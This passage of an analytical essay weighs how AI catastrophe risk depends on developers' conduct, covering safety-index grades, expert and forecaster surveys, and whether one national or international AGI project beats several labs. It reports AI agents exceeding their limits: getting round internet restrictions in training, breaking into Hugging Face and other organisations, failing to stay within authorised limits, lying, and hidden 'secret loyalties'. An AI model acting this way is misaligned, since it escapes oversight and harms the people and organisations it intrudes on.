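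In September, another OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions during training. The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

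These decisions show that $w$ is above zero at both companies. The best evidence is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, a planned product, because of test results. The summer's pauses came after systems had broken into other organisations, and pausing afterwards only works for failures that people can recover from. The pauses also lasted weeks, whereas Gan's main example is a pause of a year. Nobody can calculate $w$ from these decisions alone, because that also requires knowing how often a company saw bad results and carried on, which companies have less reason to publish.

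Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two rounds of pauses. He called for independent evaluators, whom he and Altman have promised to admit, for coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and for cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Admitting them is the one step of the three that a company can take without slowing down. The essay is consistent with the February policy, since Amodei wants everyone to slow down together and has not promised that Anthropic will do so alone.

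### How far apart are the companies?

The most systematic comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct in six areas, including existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the companies that did not answer the institute's survey.

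| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

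Companies differ widely in what they publish, test and promise, but much less in existential safety, the area most relevant to the estimates, where even the leaders got a D+. The reviewers found no meaningful safety team at xAI, which would put it near Greenblatt's Plan E. They were also unimpressed by techniques such as reading a model's reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

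Some of the low grades may reflect missing information, since the four companies that ignored the survey have the four lowest scores. The reviewers could choose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for a prohibition. The evidence stops on 3 June, before the summer's incidents and pauses. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, complained that companies now plan to release even demonstrably unsafe systems. OpenAI later did the opposite in its decision about GPT-6.1.

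Nobody has shown how to convert these grades into probabilities of catastrophe. A company could improve its grade by publishing a fuller safety framework without making its models safer. Accident records don't provide a ranking either, because a company with no known incidents may have weaker models or publish less. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two best scores in the index, both had models that broke into other organisations' systems this year, but they also build some of the most capable models and disclose more than most of their competitors.

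## How far the numbers can be trusted

Every conditional estimate rests on judgment, because no formula turns a company's conduct into a probability of catastrophe. A handful of people, many of whom work together, made most of the judgments behind the figures so far. Even Gan's model doesn't add an independent estimate, because he tuned it to reproduce the AI Futures Project's 75% and 40%.

Suppose that $n$ forecasters are equally accurate, but their errors have a correlation $\rho$ because they have read the same arguments and talked to the same people. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

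$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, five forecasters would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would still provide less than 1.25 independent ones.

The direction of the effects has broader support than their size. Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built their models of racing without the AI Futures Project's numbers, and in all of them competition can push developers into taking more risk. But the models all assume that hurrying or skimping on safety is dangerous, so their results are not evidence that it is. The models also don't show whether a race adds five percentage points of risk or fifty.

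### Conditional and causal claims

States may cooperate mainly in futures where the danger has become visible, as in the earlier example of governments that require care only after an accident. If AI is also harder to control in those futures, conditional estimates understate what a policy would achieve.

Suppose, using a new set of invented numbers, that hard and easy worlds are equally likely, and that a careful project arises in 40% of the hard worlds and 10% of the easy ones. In the rest, developers race. The table shows how 100 such futures would divide.

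| | Hard worlds | Easy worlds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with the project | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Risk with the project | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Futures with a race | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Risk in a race | 80% | 20% | 44% |

The last column gives the two conditional estimates:

$$P(C \mid \text{project}) = \frac{20 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 0.05}{25} = 0.33$$

$$P(C \mid \text{race}) = \frac{30 \times 0.8 + 45 \times 0.2}{75} = 0.44$$

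The project reduces the risk by 27.5 percentage points on average, two and a half times the 11-point gap between the conditional estimates. The risk would be $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$ if developers raced in every future, and $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 22.5\%$ if every future had the project. The gap between the conditional estimates is smaller because four fifths of the projects are in hard worlds, compared with two fifths of the races.

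People campaigning for a project need a slightly different figure, because they can change the outcome only in futures that would otherwise have had a race. Two fifths of those futures are hard, so a project would cut the risk across all of them from 44% to 19%.

The bias reverses if projects arise mainly in easy worlds. A slow takeoff gives governments time to negotiate and researchers time to repair what goes wrong. Competent governments may be better at both reaching agreements and handling accidents. If the project arises in 10% of hard worlds and 40% of easy ones, the conditional estimates become 12% with the project and 56% in a race, a gap of 44 points, although the project does as much good as before.

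Greenblatt's estimates could be too high or too low. They are conditional on political will, and a frightening accident is one way of getting it, so alignment may be harder where there is more political will. The earlier calculation of the benefit of moving a company from one of his plans to the next assumed that alignment is equally difficult in all of them. If it isn't, and is harder where there is more will, the calculation understates the benefit of moving up.

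Forecasters could avoid much of the problem by choosing a condition whose cause is unrelated to how hard alignment is. For example, they could estimate the risk if a careful project existed only because one candidate had won a very close election.

### What larger groups say

None of the main surveys asked how the risk depends on who builds the AI. The closest question is about speed, and it is covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute regularly polls a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and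 if progress is rapid, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The scenarios specify what AI can do by 2030, but not why. Progress might be slow because the research turns out to be hard, in which case nobody has a dangerous system. It might also be slow because governments are holding it back, and then somebody could still break the rules. The 2% covers both cases, so it doesn't show that deliberately slowing AI down would cut the risk this century by four fifths.

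Another difficulty is that the experts' estimates already include some of the precautions a government would want to vary. In explaining their estimates, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Combining the two columns into one overall risk requires the chance of each scenario. In its first round of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that reality most resembled the rapid scenario. Its report originally presented the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The two are different, because if all the panellists were certain that the share would be 23%, they would all be certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute corrected the wording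 after forum users objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking about conduct. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts' average estimate of the probability that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 is 21.5%, the figure in Scribner's chart. If they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate is 12%. For competitive dynamics, where companies or states racing each other release unsafe systems, the estimate falls from 16.6% to 7% with such efforts.

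A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. That is a much lower threshold than an AI takeover. Saeri and colleagues described the efforts only briefly and warn that the experts may have imagined different policies. They also can't tell whether the largest reductions are in the risks that are easiest to reduce or in those that started highest.

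The other groups gave estimates with no condition about speed or conduct. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a joint exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute in which two of these groups took part, one concerned about AI and one sceptical of the danger. The median for Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers is as quoted by AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

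| Group | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Extremely bad outcomes such as extinction | Median about 5% |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| 11 concerned participants | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
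| 11 sceptical participants | April–May 2023 | Same | Median 0.12% |

The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 were at 70% or above. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work in AI safety and to be invited to a summit on existential risk, so the median can't represent expert opinion in general. The respondents also disagreed about what counted as a catastrophe. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and another didn't count disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future. Nobody asked them to assume a particular developer, but at least one attributed the risk to competition between companies and countries.

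Grace's sample is far larger and less selected for concern about AI, but it is three years old, and its respondents were very sensitive to wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, but when asked whether every occupation could be fully automated, they didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are almost the same and the answers are 69 years apart, so the 5% probably depends a good deal on wording too.

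Samotsvety's 25% is an overall estimate, but Gan's lower-risk run uses it as the risk of a full-speed takeoff, which the forecasters would presumably put higher. A commenter on an older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, had collected many such estimates in a database and warned that most aren't directly comparable.

Governments may care more about how much risk their own officials will accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the US national security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, supported the survey. The finding suggests some demand for caution, but it doesn't show how high the respondents think the risk is or which policy would reduce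 it to a level they would accept.

### The sceptics' much lower estimate

In the 2023 exercise, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 167 times as high as the sceptics'. Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A and E differ by a factor of only about 11. An estimate can therefore depend much more on who makes it than on who builds the AI.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open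 Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

The median participant in both the sceptical and the concerned group gave AI about a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly even then. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They also thought that AI systems would less often develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond to the danger.

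Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter supported the sceptics by listing things that have never happened, such as a highly deadly technology being cheap and easy to copy, or a supply chain being able to run without people. The concerned group started instead from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species often wipes out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

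It isn't obvious which side's argument needs more steps. The concerned group summarised its position as saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which would make the sceptics the ones relying on a chain of steps. The sceptics would answer that humanity has many independent ways to stop a disaster and needs only one to work, which is the structure Cappelen and colleagues use. Historical precedent can't settle this, because no past AI has been better than people at nearly everything.

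Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI will cause major falls in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups disagreed much more about this century than about the long run.

If the sceptics are right about this century, a slowdown that gives up large benefits is hard to justify. Bostrom's 62 million deaths a year are about 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths and only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least 0.8 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 0.12%, even removing all the risk would not justify a year's delay. The sceptics would probably also doubt that superintelligence could save so many people so soon,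 and on that view delay would lead to fewer deaths than this calculation assumes. Measures that cause little delay, such as monitoring AI agents more closely, could still be worthwhile.

The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so an average of the two groups' estimates would be weak evidence of the true risk. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) also reported the results in the journal *Risk Analysis*, but the estimates date from 2023, three years before a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sceptics had expected real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to change their minds more than theory would, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

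### Do averages mislead?

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, derives a low estimate of AI risk from the answers of people worried about it. His contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires several steps to all happen. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in existential risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. He asked them about six steps that follow the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including whether alignment is hard and whether a misaligned system could gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI.

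Bates objects that this ignores how widely the answers vary. He simulated 5,000 imaginary forecasters by drawing an answer to each question at random from the people who had responded, then multiplying the answers. High and low answers don't cancel out in this calculation, because if one step has a probability of 5%, the total can't exceed 5%, however likely the other steps are. About half of the imaginary forecasters ended up with a total below 3%, and only about 5% with a total of 50% or above. Bates's summary estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. He concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

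Several commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected to summarizing the simulation with the geometric mean of the odds. They argued that if the simulation describes worlds we might be living in, the law of total probability requires an ordinary average of their risks. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 30%, the probability of catastrophe is about 15%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 2%. The ordinary average of the risks in Bates's simulation is about 9.7%.

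The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates removed extreme responses at a commenter's suggestion. The respondents' answers are inconsistent too. Their average estimate of the overall risk was 23.2% when Bates asked for it directly, but about 2.3% when he multiplied each person's answers to the six questions and averaged the results the same way as for the 1.6%. Either they overestimate the total or they underestimate some of the steps, and we can't tell which from the survey.

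Drawing each answer separately assumes that the steps are independent. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" if they aren't, and the example of hurried developers in the last section shows why they may not be. He also points out that the model includes only one AGI. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 15%. Other critics think a low answer is almost inevitable because the model leaves out alternative routes to disaster. Bates replied that they should publish their own model.

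He more usefully points out that a government might want different policies for a dangerous world and a safe one. In the example of hard and easy worlds, a careful project lowers the risk by 40 points in the hard worlds but only 15 in the easy ones, so finding out which kind we are in would be useful. We can't tell from Bates's data how likely each kind is, though. One person may answer 50% because they think survival is a matter of chance, and another may give the same answer because they think alignment is either almost certain to work or almost certain to fail. Better research could change only the second person's estimate, but Bates's survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

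### Forecasts that could be scored

An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. It is hard to judge the accuracy of forecasts of catastrophe itself, because surviving until 2100 wouldn't refute an estimate of 25%, and nobody could check the forecasts after an extinction.

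Conditional estimates are harder still to score, because a forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. If the world ends up in Greenblatt's Plan D, nobody will learn whether 7% was right for Plan A. The difference between two such estimates, which is what a government needs, never gets a direct test. Forecasters can only earn trust on nearer questions, such as these from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey:

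| Question | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if rapid |
| The same in 2028 | $35 billion if slow, $50 billion if rapid |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |

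If the damaging event in the last row happens by 2050, the experts see a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Combined with their probability that it happens by 2050, this implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the panel also forecast how long a task, as METR measures it, AI systems will soon be able to complete.

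Answers to the question about government restrictions depend heavily on what counts as a restriction. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. That didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't count either, since no government ordered it. Some panellists predicted a late date because they expected companies to hold back voluntarily.

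Participants in the 2023 exercise looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and do the most to settle their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A government might learn more about the choice of developer from forecasts about the mechanisms, such as how often labs will delay a model after a failed safety test, or how much a month of safety work will reduce a measured kind of misbehaviour.

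In 2023, both sides also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable for each forecaster, but if forecasters follow one another, a future consensus will contain fewer independent judgments than it appears to.

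## One national or Western project against several labs

A government may have to choose who builds advanced AI long before anyone can check the forecasts. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the few hundred core AGI researchers would move to a secure site and work for the government between late 2026 and 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* objects that his premises would also have predicted such projects for other important technologies that never got one.

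In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine whether the United States should have a single AGI project, created either by merging all its projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. One organisation would then do all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which produces a base model. Davidson and Hadshar treat "Western" as roughly equivalent to "American" because they expect no serious AGI developer outside the United States and China. The government would have to be heavily involved but might not own the project.

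Davidson and Hadshar don't think a single project is inevitable. If revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, the market can support at least two developers. A government that wants influence for national security reasons can also get it through contracts and partnerships.

### Less competition at home

Merging the labs would end the competition that makes them hurry in Gan's model. Davidson and Hadshar expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one organisation can still compete, and regulation could restrain several labs without a merger. Competition can also make AI safer if labs look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and win customers with safer products.

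Later events have weakened the argument about customers. One of the post's critics noted in a later comment that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable. Amodei also no longer thinks a race to the top is enough.

Davidson evidently wrote the reply to that comment. He had become more worried about racing but still thought two projects were probably better than one. He also thought two were probably better than six, so his objection to a single project is not an argument for having as many labs as possible.

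### A longer lead over China, or a faster China

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the best American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and twelve months ahead of China. If the lab pauses alone, it loses its lead after two months. A single American project could pause for twelve months before losing its lead, and might gain more time by pooling the country's chips. This is probably the best argument for merging, although a rule binding every American lab would also allow a twelve-month pause.

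China might respond by merging its own projects. If pooling chips gained the United States six months and merging gained China eight, the American lead would shrink from twelve months to ten. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025) quotes a similar argument from Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors. They say a Manhattan Project for AGI rests on the assumption that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, without trying to prevent it.

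A merged project might not be faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect more bureaucracy and less innovation. A commenter on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that one project would probably be run less well than the best of several, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and management. Another commenter blames centralised funding for slow progress in nuclear fusion, where supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century. Someone else replied that the necessary magnets and electronics didn't exist yet.

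People who fear misalignment might see slower progress as an advantage. The paper treats that view as reasonable but opposes delay that also makes the project less competent, because safety work during the takeoff will require good judgment about priorities.

A pause is also easier to carry out with one project than with several, because fewer people have to agree and researchers can investigate a warning sign without an American rival overtaking them. The authors accept this, but point out that pausing a project founded to beat China might be politically harder at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect that any country in the race will prioritize getting AGI first over reducing risk.

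### Stealing the models

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy of it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing weights. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to that help. But it might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also have more people who could leak secrets than the labs it replaced. For example, a national project with 1,000 employees would have more potential leakers than three labs with 100 each.

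One critic of the post thinks that several labs are much easier to rob because a thief needs to succeed only once. In his made-up example, an attacker has a 50% chance against a single project. If the attacker has to divide the effort among three labs, the chance against each falls to 33%, but the chance of robbing at least one is

$$1 - 0.67^3 \approx 0.70$$

To be as secure as the single project, each lab would have to keep an attacker's chance of success to about 21%. The example assumes that the three attacks succeed or fail independently and that attackers try no harder to steal from the single project than from the three labs combined. If extra effort raised the chance of a successful theft from the single project to 70%, its advantage would disappear.

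Another commenter argued that the incentive to steal a model depends on what it can do, whoever built it. The authors replied that a national project would also show Chinese leaders that the United States considered AGI decisive and perhaps meant to dominate, which would give them more reason to steal the model.

One author expects that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth level of the five-level security scale, and maybe the fifth. If so, the labs could be secure enough without merging. Merging would probably do more to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and the strongest motive to try.

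### Who controls the project?

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about power concentration. A merger would remove rival labs, which are best able to expose a project's abuses because they have the expertise to notice if an AI system has secret loyalties (a hidden bias towards its developers or some small group). A single project would also have no competitive reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have access only to much weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government than several labs could be, since they would all have to deal with the same president.

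Automation would also weaken the check that employees provide, since people who want to misuse a company today need many of its employees to cooperate. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that a firm becomes easier to seize as it becomes more automated, and that a government which forces its way into AI development could itself become the centre of power.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a successful single project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts those who use it. He thinks power corrupts mainly by insulating people from others. Most people and companies behave well partly because those around them reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Somebody powerful enough to ignore those pressures also stops hearing criticism. He also argues that a very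 powerful organisation attracts people who want to control it.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks it would be wrong for the project to take control of the world even if it then treated everyone kindly, because people would live at its mercy. Three projects could avoid much of this by competing for customers and punishing one another's abuses, as long as they didn't collude. His essay is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that a single project may be inevitable or even the best option available.

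A government could build safeguards into a single project by letting other companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But the project would follow these rules only as long as the government enforced them, whereas a lab with rivals can lose customers if it treats them badly. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

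Having several labs isn't always safer in this respect. Fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal secret loyalties. A single project might even spread power more widely if it slowed the United States enough for China to keep up, though the authors give this possibility little weight.

Their best guess is that merging would probably be bad overall, because it would concentrate power. They stress how uncertain this is, and they tell readers not to be very confident that merging would be good. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do, and they haven't modelled how to trade it off against the risk from concentrated power.

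### How much power concentration would cancel the benefit?

A simple version of that trade-off needs two probabilities. Let $t$ be the chance of an AI takeover, and $s$ the chance that a small group of people uses AI to seize power if there is no AI takeover. The overall risk is

$$R = t + (1-t)\,s$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that several labs carry a 40% risk of takeover and then a 5% risk of a seizure of power. Their overall risk is $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.05$, or 43%. If a single project halves the takeover risk to 20%, its overall risk is $0.20 + 0.80s$. It is worse than several labs if

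$$s > \frac{0.43 - 0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.29$$

The single project can therefore be the safer choice even if it is nearly six times as likely to end in a seizure of power. That result depends heavily on the takeover risks. Every row below keeps the risk of a seizure with several labs at 5%.

| Takeover risk, several labs | Takeover risk, one project | Overall risk, several labs | One project is worse if its seizure risk exceeds |
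|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% | 43% | 29% |
| 40% | 30% | 43% | 19% |
| 40% | 40% | 43% | 5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 76% | 62% |

People who put the takeover risk at 10%, roughly Davidson and Hadshar's upper limit, should reject a merger that halves it if the merger more than doubles the risk of a seizure. People who put it at 75%, as Lifland does for a race, could accept a merger even if, once AI takeover was avoided, a seizure was more likely than not. One commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar's verdict depended entirely on their low estimate of takeover risk. Davidson and Hadshar replied that merging might not be good even if the estimate were much higher, because it could intensify the race with China. In the fourth row, for example, merging doesn't reduce the takeover risk, so any increase in the risk of a seizure makes it the worse choice.

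The calculation also treats a seizure of power and an AI takeover as equally bad. The 29% threshold rises to 54% if a seizure of power is half as bad as an AI takeover, and falls to 16% if it is twice as bad. The same commenter would prefer rule by almost any group of humans to a permanent loss of human control. The authors replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

### A project that only trains base models

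A government could try to keep the risk of a seizure of power low by limiting the single project's role. In a proposal from the discussion of the post, the project only trains base models and tests them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The companies compete for customers, but only the project may increase the computing power used for pre-training, so American labs can't race each other at that stage.

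The design still concentrates some power in the project, which would have the strongest models before anyone else and could adapt them to do AI research. Cotton-Barratt worries about the single point of control in a similar arrangement, because somebody has to keep licensing the models to all the companies on equal terms. The companies might also race at the later stages of training, if those stages can add dangerous capabilities.

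A central body could instead leave the labs separate but require its approval before any of them trained a significantly more capable system. Davidson and Hadshar don't call this centralisation, because no organisation would have sole control of the technology, but one critic would, because a single authority decides who may train what. This design would limit racing in much the same way as a single project, but it leaves several organisations able to build and inspect advanced AI.

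### More gambles or more chances?

The critic who worried about theft also makes a more basic argument for fewer developers, which applies even if the labs don't hurry. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Each project draws its own ball, and he believes one bad draw could be enough for a catastrophe because destroying humanity is easier than defending it. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

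Davidson replied that one good project might save the rest. It could share an alignment method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or show that careful development can be profitable. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment.

| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety if one aligned system protects everyone | 40% | 92% |
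| Chance of safety if one misaligned system destroys everyone | 40% | 1% |

The projects wouldn't be fully independent, because labs read the same research and use similar methods. In the extreme case, all five succeed or fail together, and the number of projects makes no difference. Davidson expects good projects to do more good than bad ones do harm at AI's present level and for the next few years. He thinks this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world.

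The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, or that evidence of danger would change much unless a government acted on it. Davidson expected strong evidence of scheming to make every lab more careful. The break-ins of summer 2026 weren't necessarily scheming, but the pauses that followed at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that evidence of danger changes what labs do, at least briefly and at the lab that caused the accident.

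### A single project is not necessarily a careful one

Low estimates of takeover risk for careful developers mostly depend on time and restraint, though they are sometimes used to argue for a single project. Greenblatt's 7% depends on international cooperation and about ten years of lead time, and Lifland's 28% is for a deal that leaves dozens of companies developing AI. Greenblatt's Plan B is closer to a national project, but it is defined by the extra time the US government secures, not by the number of labs.

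Merging the labs would change who employs the researchers, but a national project that raced China could be as short of time, and as unwilling to stop, as the hurried lab in the earlier example. The US-China Commission explicitly proposed racing, and according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a US project might try to automate AI research as fast as possible.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks how to ensure that such a project has leaders who believe catastrophe is possible and care about the risks, benign and publicly stated goals, and commitments about when to stop. Merging the labs would not guarantee any of these. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post feared that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which recommends ways to make a national project safer,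 warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo.

Several labs also need a competent government to regulate them, so an incompetent government would make both options riskier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under a competent government the overall risk is 20% with one project and 25% with several labs, and that under an incompetent one it is 70% with one project and 55% with several labs. Incompetence adds more risk with a single project because nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. With these numbers, the single project is the better choice only if the chance of a competent government is above 75%.

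Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. They would rather see work on security and on detecting secret loyalties, which would help in either case. One commenter agreed because the president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to merge the labs, but would leave the design of the project to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

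## International projects, verified slowdowns and halts

Officials designing a national project could invite allied governments to share control of it. That would address part of Davidson and Hadshar's worry about power, but it wouldn't determine how fast the project goes or who else is building AI. Some international designs leave only one project building advanced AI, others add a project to the existing ones, and a halt leaves none. An estimate of the risk from "a careful international project" means little unless the forecaster says which design they are assuming.

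### A joint project on the model of Intelsat

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes in detail how countries could build AGI together, and includes a draft treaty. It bases the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

The United States would found the project with eight allies. Four are its closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The members would pay for much larger training runs than today's and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Nobody in a member country could train a frontier model without the project's permission.

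Votes would depend on equity. The United States would get 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as which company to hire or when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this compromise gives allies real influence but limits it to a few decisions, which makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

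The voting rule has a weakness because shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two thirds. Only the founders' separate agreement would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty omits that condition.

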